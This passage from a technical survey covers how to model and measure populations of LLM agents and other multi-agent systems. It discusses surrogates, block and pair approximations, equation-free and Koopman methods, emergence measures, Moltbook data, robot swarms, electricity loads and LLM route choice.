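Agents that respond only to their contacts are harder to model because the average is a poor guide to what any one of them sees. Itkin's reproduction of Smallville, a simulated town of 25 LLM agents, shows how much the network matters. In the original simulation, a party invitation spread by word of mouth to 13 agents. In the reproduction, which used fitted probabilities of passing it on, the invitation reached about 7 agents when each had four acquaintances, 11 with six and 19 with ten. It reached all 25 when every informed agent could talk to everyone. Itkin didn't have the original network, so he could show only that a realistic number of acquaintances gives roughly the original result.

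### Blocks, pairs and memory

If communities cause the error, a block model corrects it by tracking one average per community. Blocks can also group agents with similar numbers of contacts. *Collaborative QA using Interacting LLMs* (2025) uses the same rate equation for all LLMs that receive answers from the same number of others. An LLM's chance of changing state depends on how many of those answers are truthful and how many are hallucinated. Itkin used 13 such blocks for a simulated epidemic, and the typical error in daily deaths was 22, compared with 48 for a model in which everyone mixes evenly.

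When neighbours become alike by influencing one another, blocks do not help, but a modeller can use a pair approximation, which also tracks how often linked agents are in each combination of states. If half the agents hold each of two opinions, and opinions are unrelated to links, half the links join agents who disagree. If like-minded agents cluster so that this share falls to 10%, an agent that copies a random contact changes opinion a fifth as often as the average alone implies.

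The equation for pairs depends in turn on chains of three agents. The modeller closes it by assuming that the states of the two end agents are independent, given the state of the middle agent. This assumption is weakest where many of an agent's contacts also interact with one another.

Memory needs a repair of its own. Leaving out part of each agent's state can make the past useful for prediction, as merging the writing and coding agents did. A memory kernel adds past values to the equation, each with its own weight. To measure one, Itkin gave DeepSeek controlled histories of earlier interactions and asked it to update an attitude a after meeting a partner with attitude p. He fitted

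a(t+1) − a(t) ≈ Σ K(τ) · (p(t−τ) − a(t)),

where τ counts interactions into the past. The current partner's weight, K(0), was 0.27, and the past carried 47% as much weight as the present. So an agent at 0 that meets a partner at 1 moves to 0.27 if its earlier partners were at 0, and to about 0.40 if they were at 1 too. Nearly all the past weight fell on the last few interactions, so a model needs only a short history.

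A model of AgentSociety, the simulated city, needs both pairs and memory. The city's blocks of agents polarise in opposite directions, so a model that tracks only the average predicts no polarisation. Itkin's model with pairs and memory reproduced the polarisation, and most of it disappeared when he removed the memory. However, he used LLM decisions to fit only the rate at which agents adopt others' views, and assumed the rest of the mechanism.

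### Blind tests of the classification

Itkin wrote down predictions before running his main tests. In the first test, he simulated epidemics on contact networks that he had not used for calibration, and all three predicted trends appeared.

In the second, he fitted surrogates to DeepSeek's work and consumption decisions and gave them a signal that they all shared, that each agent misread independently, or that members of each community misread in the same way. All five predictions for consumption held, but two of the five for work failed. The error from independent misreadings should have fallen with N but stayed at 0.018. The community floor should have fallen fourfold between 5 and 80 communities but fell by a factor of only 1.93. Itkin then calculated that curvature would produce a floor of 0.018 and a factor of about 2.0. The agreement is impressive because he adjusted nothing to get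 it, but he found this explanation after seeing the results.

Itkin repeated the test with 13 sets of decisions from models by five companies. The three core predictions held for 12 of the 13 sets: the error vanishes with a shared signal, communities leave an error floor, and a block model repairs it. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, for which the block model reduced the error by less than the half that Itkin had required. Curvature varied much more than these core results. Across the models, the bias ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.018, and N* from about 100,000 down to 140. A modeller can therefore classify a population from its design, but has to measure curvature again for each LLM.

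In OASIS, the simulated social network, an operator can move a population from one class to another by changing how posts are recommended. One recommender, modelled on Reddit, shows everyone the same ranking of popular posts, while the other chooses posts by interest, so each community sees its own selection. Itkin fitted one rule to 800 DeepSeek decisions and used it with both. With the common ranking, the error of the average-only model almost vanished. With the interest-based feed, the error reached a floor that fell as 1/√B, and a block model removed that floor. The fitted response was symmetric, so curvature played no part. An operator who switches feeds may therefore need a new macro model even if the agents stay the same.

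Itkin acknowledges several limits. He treats the coarse-graining error as the sum of parts from interactions, memory and curvature, which is a rule of thumb, not a theorem. Most of the results rest on one LLM, DeepSeek, and the macro values changed when he tried related models. He kept the advance predictions in his own repository and added each one together with its result, so readers cannot tell from the record which came first. The large populations in these tests consisted of surrogates, so the tests show how the errors of simple models scale, but they don't show that a million LLM agents would behave as the surrogates do.

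### Better predictions of agents, worse forecasts of the group

His follow-up, *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, compares surrogates that use different information against real LLM populations. It uses 9,455 recorded discussions in which 32 agents repeatedly stated whether they agreed with a claim. Adding neighbours' opinions to the population average improved predictions of an agent's next opinion in all 16 combinations of LLM, type of question and test setting. It also improved group forecasts in 14 of them, but clearly in only 6. Adding past opinions improved individual predictions in 15 of the 16 but had no clear effect on group forecasts overall.

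A surrogate can get better at predicting individual agents while getting worse at predicting the group. For Llama agents discussing subjective questions on new networks, adding neighbours' opinions as an input improved individual predictions but raised the error in the group's average opinion from 0.42 to 0.53, on a scale from −1 to 1. A surrogate that ignored other agents had an error of 0.17. Itkin picked this case because it was striking, so it isn't typical, but Mi and colleagues found the same pattern when their best predictor of single posts did worse on whole discussions. In a simulation, a surrogate responds to opinions that other surrogates produced, so small errors can lead it into situations unlike those in its training data.

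A simple surrogate can forecast better than a more complex one. In a further test on 24 new statements, Itkin gave the surrogates data from three rounds and used them to forecast the next three. For Qwen agents, he compared a neighbour-based surrogate, adjusted to the observed rounds, with a model that had just two parameters, the probability that an agent that now agrees will agree in the next round and the same probability for an agent that now disagrees. The two-parameter model's squared error was less than a tenth of the neighbour-based surrogate's. None of these experiments had more than 128 agents, and they established neither the 1/√N decline nor an error floor.

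### Learning the macro dynamics directly

The third option skips the agents' rules. Ioannis Kevrekidis and colleagues pioneered equation-free methods for systems whose macro variables seem to follow an equation that nobody can write down. The modeller runs the detailed simulation in short bursts and uses each burst in place of the equation. *Coarse Graining the Dynamics of Heterogeneous Oscillators in Networks with Spectral Gaps* (2011) outlines the basic cycle.

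Suppose the macro variable is the share of agents that use a certain file format, starting at 40%. The modeller first creates a full population with that share, a step called lifting. She simulates it for five rounds, discards the first few, and computes the share in each remaining round, a step called restriction. If the share ends at 45% and has been rising by 1 point per round, she extrapolates 20 rounds ahead to 65%, creates a new population with that share, and repeats the cycle. This covers 25 rounds but requires simulating only five. The jump must be short enough for the trend to stay roughly constant.

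Short bursts of simulation can also locate equilibria. If Φ(u) is the share after a burst that starts from u, an equilibrium is a solution of Φ(u) = u, and a standard root-finding method can compute it. *Equation-Free Multiscale Computations in Social Networks* (2009) applies this to agents on networks. The method also finds unstable equilibria, such as the share at which a population tips from one format to another, which an ordinary simulation may never find because it moves away from them.

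The method works only if the macro variables close and the details of lifting soon stop affecting the simulation. *Multiscale analysis of re-entrant production lines* recommends testing whether different ways of lifting give the same macro result. The second condition is a serious difficulty for LLM agents, because a modeller who creates a population has to invent the agents' memories. In the naming game, five new games replace all of an agent's invented memories, but invented memories in a permanent file may influence an agent for the whole simulation.

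Niemann, Klus and Schütte (2020), in *Data-driven model reduction of agent-based systems using the Koopman generator*, go a step further and use the bursts to find an explicit equation. From each starting value x, they run many simulations for a short time τ. They estimate the drift b, which is the average rate of change, and the diffusion a, which measures random variation:

b(x) ≈ average of (X(τ) − x)/τ and a(x) ≈ average of (X(τ) − x)²/τ.

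The Koopman operator takes any function f of the macro variable and gives its expected value a time t later. The operator's generator, L, gives the rate at which that expected value starts to change. With one macro variable,

Lf = b · f′ + ½a · f″.

Choosing f = x gives Lf = b, and choosing f = x² gives Lf = 2xb + a, so both b and a can be recovered from L. Niemann and colleagues choose a set of simple functions, usually powers of x, and use least squares to find the matrix that best represents L on them.

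For example, suppose agents copy one another and switch to option A at twice the rate at which they switch away from it. If the share using A is 0.40 and averages 0.4024 after a time of 0.01, the drift is 0.24. If the drift is 0.16 at a share of 0.2 and 0.25 at 0.5, all three values fit b = x − x², where b is the drift and x is the share, and the modeller can use this equation for any share. She needs many runs to estimate the drift because, with 5,000 agents, chance alone moves the share by about 0.0012 in that time, half as much as the drift does. Averaging 100 runs reduces the error in the drift to about 5%.

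Niemann and colleagues tested the method on a similar population with three options, for which the correct equation is known. With 5,000 agents, the fitted equation reproduced the mean and spread of each option's share almost perfectly. With only 10 agents, extra runs did not improve the fitted equation, because the shares move in large jumps that a smooth equation can't represent.

Network structure causes the same problem here as it does with surrogates. When the population consisted of two loosely connected clusters, Niemann and colleagues needed separate shares for each cluster. On a random network of 500 agents with about 50 contacts each, forecasts were good at first but later deteriorated.

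A fitted equation can also miss rare outcomes. The researchers applied the method to simulated predators and prey and found that it reproduced their cycles qualitatively. But in 42 of the 1,000 simulations used for comparison, the predators died out and the prey multiplied without limit. The researchers left these runs out of the average, though anyone estimating how often a population collapses would need them.

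The method is hard to apply directly to LLM agents because it needs so many runs. For the two clusters, of 100 agents in total, Niemann and colleagues used 1,000 starting states with 1,000 runs each. If each LLM agent made just one decision per run, this would take 100 million calls. A modeller can instead fit surrogates to a few thousand decisions and learn the macro equation from their simulations, but the equation will then reproduce any errors in the surrogates.

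## Measuring properties that only the population has

Surrogates and fitted equations predict a macro variable that the modeller has already chosen. She may also want to find out what a population does that its agents don't do alone. An emergent property arises from the agents' interaction, and no single agent has it. Examples are a shared convention and the shape of a flock. She can look for such properties without assuming that the population is a collective agent with a goal.

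### Order parameters and their fluctuations

An order parameter is a macro variable that is near zero when agents are disorganised and clearly different from zero when they are organised. For a flock, one can draw each bird's heading as an arrow of length 1, average the arrows, and use the length of the average as the order parameter. It is 1 if all birds fly the same way and close to 0 if they fly in random directions. When each agent holds one of two opinions, the order parameter is m, the lead of one opinion over the other.

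In the forum model of De Marzo and colleagues, where dm/dt = tanh(βm) − m, the population takes sides only if the majority force β is above 1. A modeller can see this threshold coming while m is still near zero. A small lead shrinks at a rate of 1 − β, so the recovery time is 1/(1 − β). Meanwhile, chance keeps creating new leads. With N agents, it adds 2/N to the variance of m per unit of time, while the pull back to zero removes 2(1 − β) times the variance. The two balance when the variance is 1/(N(1 − β)). For 10,000 agents:

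| β | Recovery time | Standard deviation of m | Correlation of m with its value one time unit later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.014 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.032 | 0.90 |

Some researchers use entropy instead, which measures uncertainty in bits and equals log₂ k for k equally likely outcomes. *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Szabo and Teo, 2015) describes a measure that equates emergence with the fall in entropy during a run. If agents start evenly spread over ten words and end up agreeing on one, entropy falls from 3.3 bits to zero. But entropy would fall just as far if the operator updated every agent to prefer the same word, without any interaction between them. The modeller also has to know which variable to measure.

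### Warnings of an abrupt change

Slow recovery is most valuable as a warning when the macro variable itself hardly moves before it jumps. Suppose that agents have a majority force of 2 and most of them hold opinion B, while their individual bias towards opinion A slowly grows:

| Bias towards A | Share holding B | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.9 |
| 0.26 | 88% | 5.4 |
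| 0.266 | 86% | 21 |

Just above 0.266, the majority for B can no longer sustain itself, and almost everyone moves to A. Before that point, B's share fell by only 12 percentage points, while the recovery time rose 17-fold. An operator can measure the recovery time by switching a few agents to A and timing the return. If she cannot intervene, she can look for rising variance in the share and a rising correlation between its successive values.

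These signs can give false alarms. Variance also rises if many owners move their agents to the same LLM, because the agents' errors become correlated. The correlation between successive values also rises if agents act less often. Recovery also slows before changes that are not abrupt. In the unbiased model, for example, the majority grows smoothly from zero as β passes 1.

Abrupt changes can also come without warning. An attacker who adds hundreds of stubborn agents at once leaves no time for a trend to appear. Small groups can switch by chance. At a bias of 0.26, the lead in a group of 100 typically fluctuates by about 0.15, and the tipping point is about 0.14 away. Purchasing agents with identical price limits stop buying all at once without influencing one another, so there is no recovery process whose slowing could give a warning.

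Short records also make estimates of correlation imprecise. If the true correlation between successive values is 0.6, an estimate from 100 observations has a standard error of about 0.08. The modeller could detect a rise to 0.9 but could not reliably detect a rise to 0.7.

### What the agents would do alone

To find emergent properties without choosing a variable first, Szabo and Teo compare a population with its own agents run separately. They study weak emergence, which covers properties that do follow from the agents' rules but that one can derive only by simulation. Their definition is

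L_ξ = L_whole − L_sum.

L_whole is the set of states that the population passes through when the agents interact. L_sum is the set of states found by running each agent alone and combining the results in every possible way. L_ξ contains the states in L_whole that are not in L_sum, so these states require interaction. An emergent property such as flocking is a pattern across several of them.

Most of the computation goes into L_sum. If n agents move around a grid of c cells and each can be in s states, the number of combinations is of order cⁿsⁿ. Szabo and Teo simulated ducks and geese on a grid of 64 cells. L_sum had 767 states with four birds and about 13.3 million with ten, which took around an hour to compute. The ten interacting birds went through only 26 states, 23 of them emergent.

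To avoid computing L_sum, Szabo and Teo estimate how much of the change since the start is due to rules about neighbours, and count a state as emergent if the estimate exceeds a threshold. This let them handle 1,024 birds on a grid of 16,384 cells in about nine hours. But 4,060 of the 4,072 states exceeded their threshold of 0.1, so the label hardly distinguished between states. They still had to define flocking themselves, as at least five birds of the same kind flying together.

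This would be even harder with LLM agents, because the simulation stops when the population returns to an earlier state, and agents that keep adding to a memory file may never return to one. A modeller can still make the same comparison by running the agents with and without messages from one another and checking whether the order parameter differs.

### When a coarser description is more informative

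Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, look for emergence in the strength of cause and effect. They ask how well one could control a system's next state by setting its present one. Their measure, effective information, rests on mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. One sets the system to each of its n states equally often, as *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) explains, and calculates the mutual information between the chosen state and the next:

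EI = (entropy of the next state overall) − (average entropy of the next state, given the chosen one).

Causal emergence occurs when merging states raises effective information (EI). *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) gives an example with four states. From any of the first three, the system moves to one of those three at random, and the fourth always leads to itself. If the system starts in each state equally often, all four are equally likely to come next, so the next state has an entropy of 2 bits overall. Given the current state, that entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for each of the first three and zero for the fourth, an average of 1.19 bits. EI is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

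Merging the first three states leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself. The overall entropy is 1 bit and every transition is certain, so EI is 1 bit. The coarse description gains 0.19 bits because it ignores random movement that nobody could control.

Critics object that this gain depends on the distribution of interventions, and *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) notes that there is no empirical reason to prefer a uniform one. In the example, setting all four states equally often puts the system in the fourth state a quarter of the time, but setting the two states that remain after merging equally often puts it there half the time. The gain disappears if this share is the same in both descriptions. Both have 0.81 bits when it is a quarter and 1 bit when it is half.

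A second objection is that EI can rise when states with different effects are merged. Suppose that the third state now leads to the fourth with probability 0.1 and otherwise to one of the first three at random. Merging the first three still raises EI, from 0.73 to 0.89 bits. The merged model gives a 3.3% chance of moving to the fourth state, the average of 0%, 0% and 10%. If the fourth state means that an agent has been hacked, the merged model no longer shows that all the danger comes from the third state. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work therefore also requires the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a given accuracy.

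One reply is that other measures of causation also show the effect. *Consilience in Causation* finds causal emergence with more than a dozen measures, under many different assumptions, and reports that EI is the most conservative of them. Hoel (2026), in *Quantifying emergent complexity*, agrees that a theory of causal emergence should not depend on a uniform distribution, though he still recommends one. His revised theory in effect divides EI by its maximum, log₂ n. It also rejects groupings that misrepresent the fine-level dynamics, and records the gain at each step of merging instead of picking a single best level.

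In the original four-state example, the revised measure rises from 0.81/2 = 0.41 to 1. If the fourth state's share stays at a quarter, the measure still rises, to 0.81. I think this only partly answers the objection, because the information is 0.81 bits at both levels and the whole gain comes from dividing by a smaller maximum.

The measure is hard to apply to a population of AI agents because it requires every transition probability and a list of groupings to compare. Ten states can be grouped in 115,975 ways, and Hoel relies on shortcuts for larger systems. The measure therefore suits a small fitted model better than the agents themselves.

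### Information that the whole has and the parts lack

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a criterion that one can calculate from records alone. It compares how well a macro variable V predicts its own future with how well the agents' separate states X₁, …, Xₙ predict it:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(Xᵢ now; V later),

where I is mutual information. If Ψ is positive, V counts as emergent.

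Suppose two agents each choose red or blue, and each agent's choices look like coin tosses. But if they match in one round they match in the next, and if they differ they differ again. Knowing whether they match in one round therefore provides 1 bit of information about whether they match in the next, while either agent's choice alone provides no information about this, so Ψ is 1. Information available only from several sources together is called synergy. Redundancy is information that several sources each carry. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

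A negative Ψ does not rule out emergence, because the sum counts redundant information repeatedly. If ten agents all hold the same random opinion and keep it, the group's opinion predicts itself with 1 bit, but so does each agent's, and Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9. This is a serious weakness for large populations that run on one LLM. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for it by adding back n − 1 times the information that all n agents share, which brings the ten agents to zero. They tested the correction on groups of ten, with the group's centre as V:

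| Group | Ψ | Corrected Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated birds in a rigid formation | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Simulated birds in a looser flock | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Real fish, average of six schools | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The corrected criterion detects emergence in the rigid formation and the fish, where the original missed it. However, Sas and colleagues take the shared information to be the smallest amount that any one animal carries. Riedl and Rosas point out that this can be an upper bound, so the corrected values may be too high.

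A positive Ψ does not prove interaction either. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and left on a table, and V is the number of heads. The current value of V gives 1.5 bits of information about its later value, and each coin gives 0.5 bits, so Ψ is 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits, although the coins never affect each other. The same can happen with any total or average over agents that have stable habits. Researchers therefore need to compare the measured value with the value they would get from agents that do not coordinate.

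### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) made such comparisons for groups of ten LLM agents. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, don't know the size of the group, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

Agents that all reason in the same way get stuck. Suppose ten agents must each say a whole number, and the numbers must add up to 93. If everyone says 9, the total of 90 is too low. If everyone then says 10, the total of 100 is too high. The group succeeds only if its members don't all say the same number, for example if three say 10 and seven say 9. Human groups solve the task by settling into different roles.

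Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character description. In the third condition, agents received personas and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind.

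He calculated Ψ with the group's error as V, and recorded each guess as its deviation from an equal share of the target. A full decomposition is impractical for six or more agents, so he measured synergy between pairs, which is the information about two agents' joint future that neither agent gives alone. He also measured how much three agents together reveal about the group's later error.

Riedl used several controls to guard against spurious synergy. He swapped guesses between agents within a round, which destroys stable roles, and shuffled short blocks of rounds, which disrupts coordination over time. He removed trends that could arise because some agents adjust faster than others. He also subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that run binary searches independently. To limit small-sample bias, he sorted guesses into two bins and used corrected entropy estimates.

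After correction, the typical Ψ was above zero in all three conditions. The evidence comes from pooling many groups: only 3.5% of single groups were significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The other measures separate the conditions more clearly:

| Condition | Groups with significant pair synergy | Information from three agents about later error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37% | None detected |
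| Persona | 44% | None detected |
| Persona and theory of mind | 18% | Clearly positive |

Agents told to think about one another (the theory-of-mind instruction) showed significant synergy least often, but their behaviour was the most closely tied to the group's result. Three agents together provided hardly more information than the most informative pair among them, so the coordination seems to work through pairs. Agents differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and most consistently when they also had the theory-of-mind instruction. Which personas a group had made no detectable difference.

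How much of this is real synergy depends on the control. With three bins instead of two and the simple search programs as the baseline, only the theory-of-mind condition showed significant pair synergy. With three bins and a plain correction for trends, only the other two conditions did. Riedl attributes the theory-of-mind condition's lack of significance there to sparse data, which is plausible, but the measure is clearly fragile even with 600 groups.

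The three conditions solved the task about equally often, so better coordination did not lead to more success. Across groups, synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to work toward the same goal and also contribute different things.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other LLMs. Llama 3.1 8B solved the task in at most 14% of groups, and the others usually failed because the agents kept overshooting together. The three larger models succeeded in 51% to 75% of groups and showed pair synergy, though for Gemini 2.0 Flash the pooled test of Ψ was not significant. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about what the others would do, until he told them to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering. All these results come from one task and small groups. In a trial with 3 to 15 agents, each extra member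 lowered the odds of success by about 8%.

### Measurements on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, allows measurements on a far larger and less controlled population. Agents post, comment and vote in topic-based forums, as people do on Reddit. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments by about 185,000 active agents. It measured how unevenly activity is spread, how measures of popularity scale, how discussions branch and how engagement changes over time, and compared the results with earlier findings about people. It found many of the regularities known from human platforms, along with some distinctive patterns that may reflect the nature of AI agents.

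Such similarities are weak evidence that the agents behave socially, because very simple processes can produce them. Suppose each new contribution either starts a thread or joins an existing one with probability proportional to that thread's size. With Moltbook's ratio of posts to comments, the number of threads above a given size falls about 16-fold for every tenfold increase in size. Human platforms have this kind of skewed distribution too, but this process produces it without anyone reading anything. A site that shows popular threads first could produce a similar pattern with almost any users.

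Researchers also disagree about how far Moltbook is a population of AI agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society* (2026) counts over two million registered agents and describes the platform as having no human users in the loop. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* acknowledges continuing debates about verification and the presence of people. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed database with millions of API keys, the credentials programs use to access a service. Wiz called Moltbook a network that "any human can control". *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a newspaper article reporting that claims on the site about an AI takeover in 2047 were apparently a prank by people.

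Even a little human steering could have a large effect on the totals. In the simple process above, the largest 1% of threads contain roughly half of all posts and comments. If people had started only those threads, roughly half the activity would have been on topics people chose, even though agents started the other 99% of threads. Owners can also steer agents indirectly through the instructions they write. The Moltbook data therefore reflect agents, owners and site design together, so they are safer for forecasting activity on the site than for inferring what agents would do by themselves.

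An operator with access to the platform could separate these influences by experiment. She could hide vote counts from a random half of the agents, or show them threads in random order, and see which regularities remain. She could also run agents with known instructions on a closed copy of the site where people cannot post.

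## Applying the models to decentralised systems

In a decentralised system, nobody sees every agent or tells each one what to do. Agents act on local information, such as a robot's sensor readings or how long a driver's trip took the day before. An operator can usually change only a few things that affect all agents, such as a timer, a price or the information they receive, and needs a reduced model to predict the effect of a change.

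### Robots that need a partner

Robot swarms are a good first case because their designers know exactly what rule each robot follows. In experiments by Ijspeert, Martinoli and colleagues, two to six small robots searched an arena for four sticks standing in holes. One robot can lift a stick only halfway, so it holds on and waits. If a second robot arrives in time, it pulls the stick out and both resume searching. Otherwise the first robot lets go after a set time. The experimenter puts each stick back, so there are always four. The robots don't communicate, and they need to detect only sticks, obstacles and whether another robot is holding a stick.

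Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, in *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the swarm by the share n of robots that are searching. In the simpler of their two versions, a waiting robot lets go at random at rate γ. If β is the number of robots per stick,

dn/dt = −n[1 − β(1 − n)] + 0.35βn(1 − n) + γ(1 − n).

The first term covers searchers that find a free stick, the second covers waiting robots that get help, and the third covers those that give up. The factor 0.35 comes from tests with two real robots, which grabbed a held stick 35% as often as a free one. One unit of time is the average time a robot takes to find a stick when all are free, about 11 seconds in this arena.

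A success requires a searching robot to meet a waiting one, so the success rate is proportional to n(1 − n) and is highest when half the robots are searching. Setting n = 1/2 and dn/dt = 0 gives the best release rate, γ = 1 − 0.675β. Two robots with four sticks should therefore wait about 17 seconds on average, and four robots about 35 seconds. Above roughly 1.5 robots per stick, a robot should wait for help however long it takes.

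The experiments showed the same two regimes, but the simple equation matches only the shape of the measured curves. Martinoli and Easton added more states, such as avoiding obstacles, and their predictions agreed closely with simulations of as few as eight robots. Lerman and colleagues show this agreement in a graph but give no percentage error. *Modeling Swarm Robotic Systems* (Martinoli, Easton and Agassounon, 2004) sets out a method for adding such detail step by step. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (2025) reports a similar pattern for robots choosing between two options. A basic rate equation captured their behaviour only qualitatively, while one that included their alternating phases of exploring and broadcasting came close to the simulated numbers.

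The simple equation can also fail badly for a small swarm. With four sticks and four robots that never let go while waiting for help, it predicts that 26% of the robots will be searching at any time. But once each robot holds a different stick, no robot is left to help and the swarm is stuck permanently. At the equation's encounter rates, this happens after only about two successes on average. A swarm of thousands with the same ratio of robots to sticks would almost never get stuck this way.

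When robots wait for a fixed time, the equation contains a delay, which causes oscillations. All robots start out searching, so many find sticks at about the same time and later give up together. The share of robots searching rises and falls before it settles, with a period that depends on the waiting time. Releasing robots at random times avoids these oscillations and has little downside, since the best waiting time for two robots is about 16 seconds with a fixed timer and 17 with a random one. Software agents that all retry a failed request after exactly one minute could produce similar oscillations, and random retry times would help.

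The effect of adding robots also depends on the spatial layout. Lerman and colleagues modelled robots that carry pucks to a home area at the edge of an arena. Each extra robot lowered the output per robot, because robots spent more time avoiding one another, and beyond a certain group size the whole task took longer. Their equations agreed well with simulations of one to ten robots, partly because the equations included an increase in the time per avoidance with group size, as occurred in the simulations. Sugawara and colleagues put the home in the centre, where there was less crowding. In their experiments, doubling the number of non-communicating robots roughly halved the task time. A model fitted to one layout may therefore give poor predictions for the other.

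These equations suit robots whose next action depends on their present state and perhaps on how long they have been in it. Agents that remember or plan need many more states, such as the 1,365 memory states in the naming game. Lerman and colleagues point out that rate equations predict averages, so they are of little use for predicting extremes such as the time needed to find the last puck.

### Electricity loads and generators

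Air conditioners can become synchronised without influencing one another. Imagine identical units that cool a room for 10 minutes, until it reaches a lower limit, and then stay off for 20 minutes, until it reaches an upper limit. Each unit needs only its own thermometer. When the units are at different points in the cycle, a third of them are on at any time. A modeller might track only this share, p, and assume that units switch on and off at constant average rates:

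dp/dt = (1 − p)/20 − p/10.

The equation correctly gives a long-run share of 1/3. Suppose the grid operator, short of power, switches every unit off for 20 minutes. According to the equation, p then climbs gradually back to 1/3 and never exceeds it. In reality, every room has reached or passed its upper temperature limit by the end of the cut, so all the units start at once and the load is three times its normal level. The equation fails because the future share of running units depends on more than the current share, and to predict the surge, the modeller also has to track how many rooms are at each temperature. The operator can reduce the surge by ending the cut at a different time for each unit.

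Building power stations is a slower decision, and here the producers do affect one another, through the price. Campi and Wu (2026), in *Mean Field Games for Renewable Energy Development*, model it as a mean-field game. Each producer needs to know its own costs and forecast the price of electricity, which falls as the average capacity μ grows. Let y be what one unit of capacity should earn, after running costs, over the rest of the period that the model covers. A producer's best rate of building is

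a = (y − c)/(2k),

where c is the cost of installing a unit and k is the extra cost of building quickly. If a is negative, the producer dismantles capacity. All producers expect the same y, so their average capacity follows

dμ/dt = −δμ + (y − c)/(2k) + shared shocks,

where δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, and the shared shocks come from regional weather and policy changes. The modeller has to solve for y and μ together, because y depends on future prices and therefore on future capacity.

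In an example with solar costs from 2024, average capacity starts at 1,000 and demand is 1,500, so the price stays at its cap of $300 per megawatt-hour. Producers build, but average capacity rises only to about 1,050 over a period of length 1. They stop building at time 0.873, because capacity is worth nothing once the model ends. When Campi and Wu double the length of the period, producers stop at 1.87, so the stopping time is an artefact of the model's end date and modellers should not read it as a forecast.

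Prices do not always correct a surplus either. With an average capacity of 2,000 and the same demand, one of the price curves still gives a price of $232.50. Building remains profitable, so the surplus grows. A regulator can offer a subsidy v for each new unit, or charge a tax if v is negative. The building rate then becomes (y − c + v)/(2k). With k = 1, as in the example, a subsidy of $10 adds 5 to the rate if y stays the same. But extra capacity lowers future prices and therefore y, so the actual increase is smaller. Campi and Wu account for this when they calculate the best subsidy. They find that it depends on market conditions and can reduce both shortages and surpluses.

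They also prove that in a market of N producers, a producer's possible gain from deviating is of the usual order, 1/√N. This result does not bound the error from choosing the wrong price curve. Detecting that error would require market data.

### LLM travellers on two roads

Route choice allows a direct comparison between people and LLM agents. *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) introduced LLMTraveler, an LLM agent that makes daily route choices. In the paper's simplest test, 16 agents choose between two identical roads each day for 100 days. A road with f travellers takes 6 + 2f minutes, so in equilibrium eight agents use each road and every trip takes 22 minutes. Each agent sees the previous day's travel time on each road and a running average that gives the latest day a weight of 0.2.

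Wang and colleagues compared the average time on road 1 with its equilibrium value. The last column below, calculated from their averages and standard deviations, shows how much longer than 22 minutes the average traveller took. The last row is for travellers who toss a coin every day.

| Travellers | Average time on road 1 (minutes) | Standard deviation | Extra time per traveller |
|---|---|---|---|
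| People in a laboratory | 22.1 | 3.6 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 13.2 | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.0 | 5.3 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7 | 4.7 | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1 | 6.2 | 11% |
| Yi-medium | 26.7 | 5.0 | 13% |
| Coin tosses | 22.0 | 4.0 | 5% |

GPT-4o's average time on road 1 was only 1.3% from equilibrium, the closest of the five LLMs. But its travellers lost by far the most time, because they crowded onto one road and then the other. All five LLM populations did worse than choosing by coin toss. The average time on a single road is therefore a poor macro variable, at least when the roads are identical. It is more informative when the roads are unequal, because choosing by coin toss can then miss the equilibrium times by 20% to 30%, while most of the LLMs came within 10%.

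The same caution applies to the 4.7% that Itkin reported for his DeepSeek surrogates. If this is the average over travellers on identical roads, choosing roads by coin toss would have done about as well.

A reduced equation explains the swings. Let f be the number of travellers on road 1, and p₁₂ and p₂₁ the probabilities of switching from road 1 to road 2 and back. The expected number the next day is

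f(t+1) = f − p₁₂ · f + p₂₁ · (16 − f).

Wang and colleagues fitted both probabilities as S-shaped functions of the difference in travel time. When road 1 was 20 minutes slower, people left it with probability 0.47 and GPT-4o agents with 0.77. With the human probabilities, one traveller too many on road 1 becomes 0.1 too few the next day, so the imbalance almost disappears. With the GPT-4o probabilities, it becomes 1.1 too few, and the imbalance grows until road 1 alternates between about 13 travellers one day and 3 the next.

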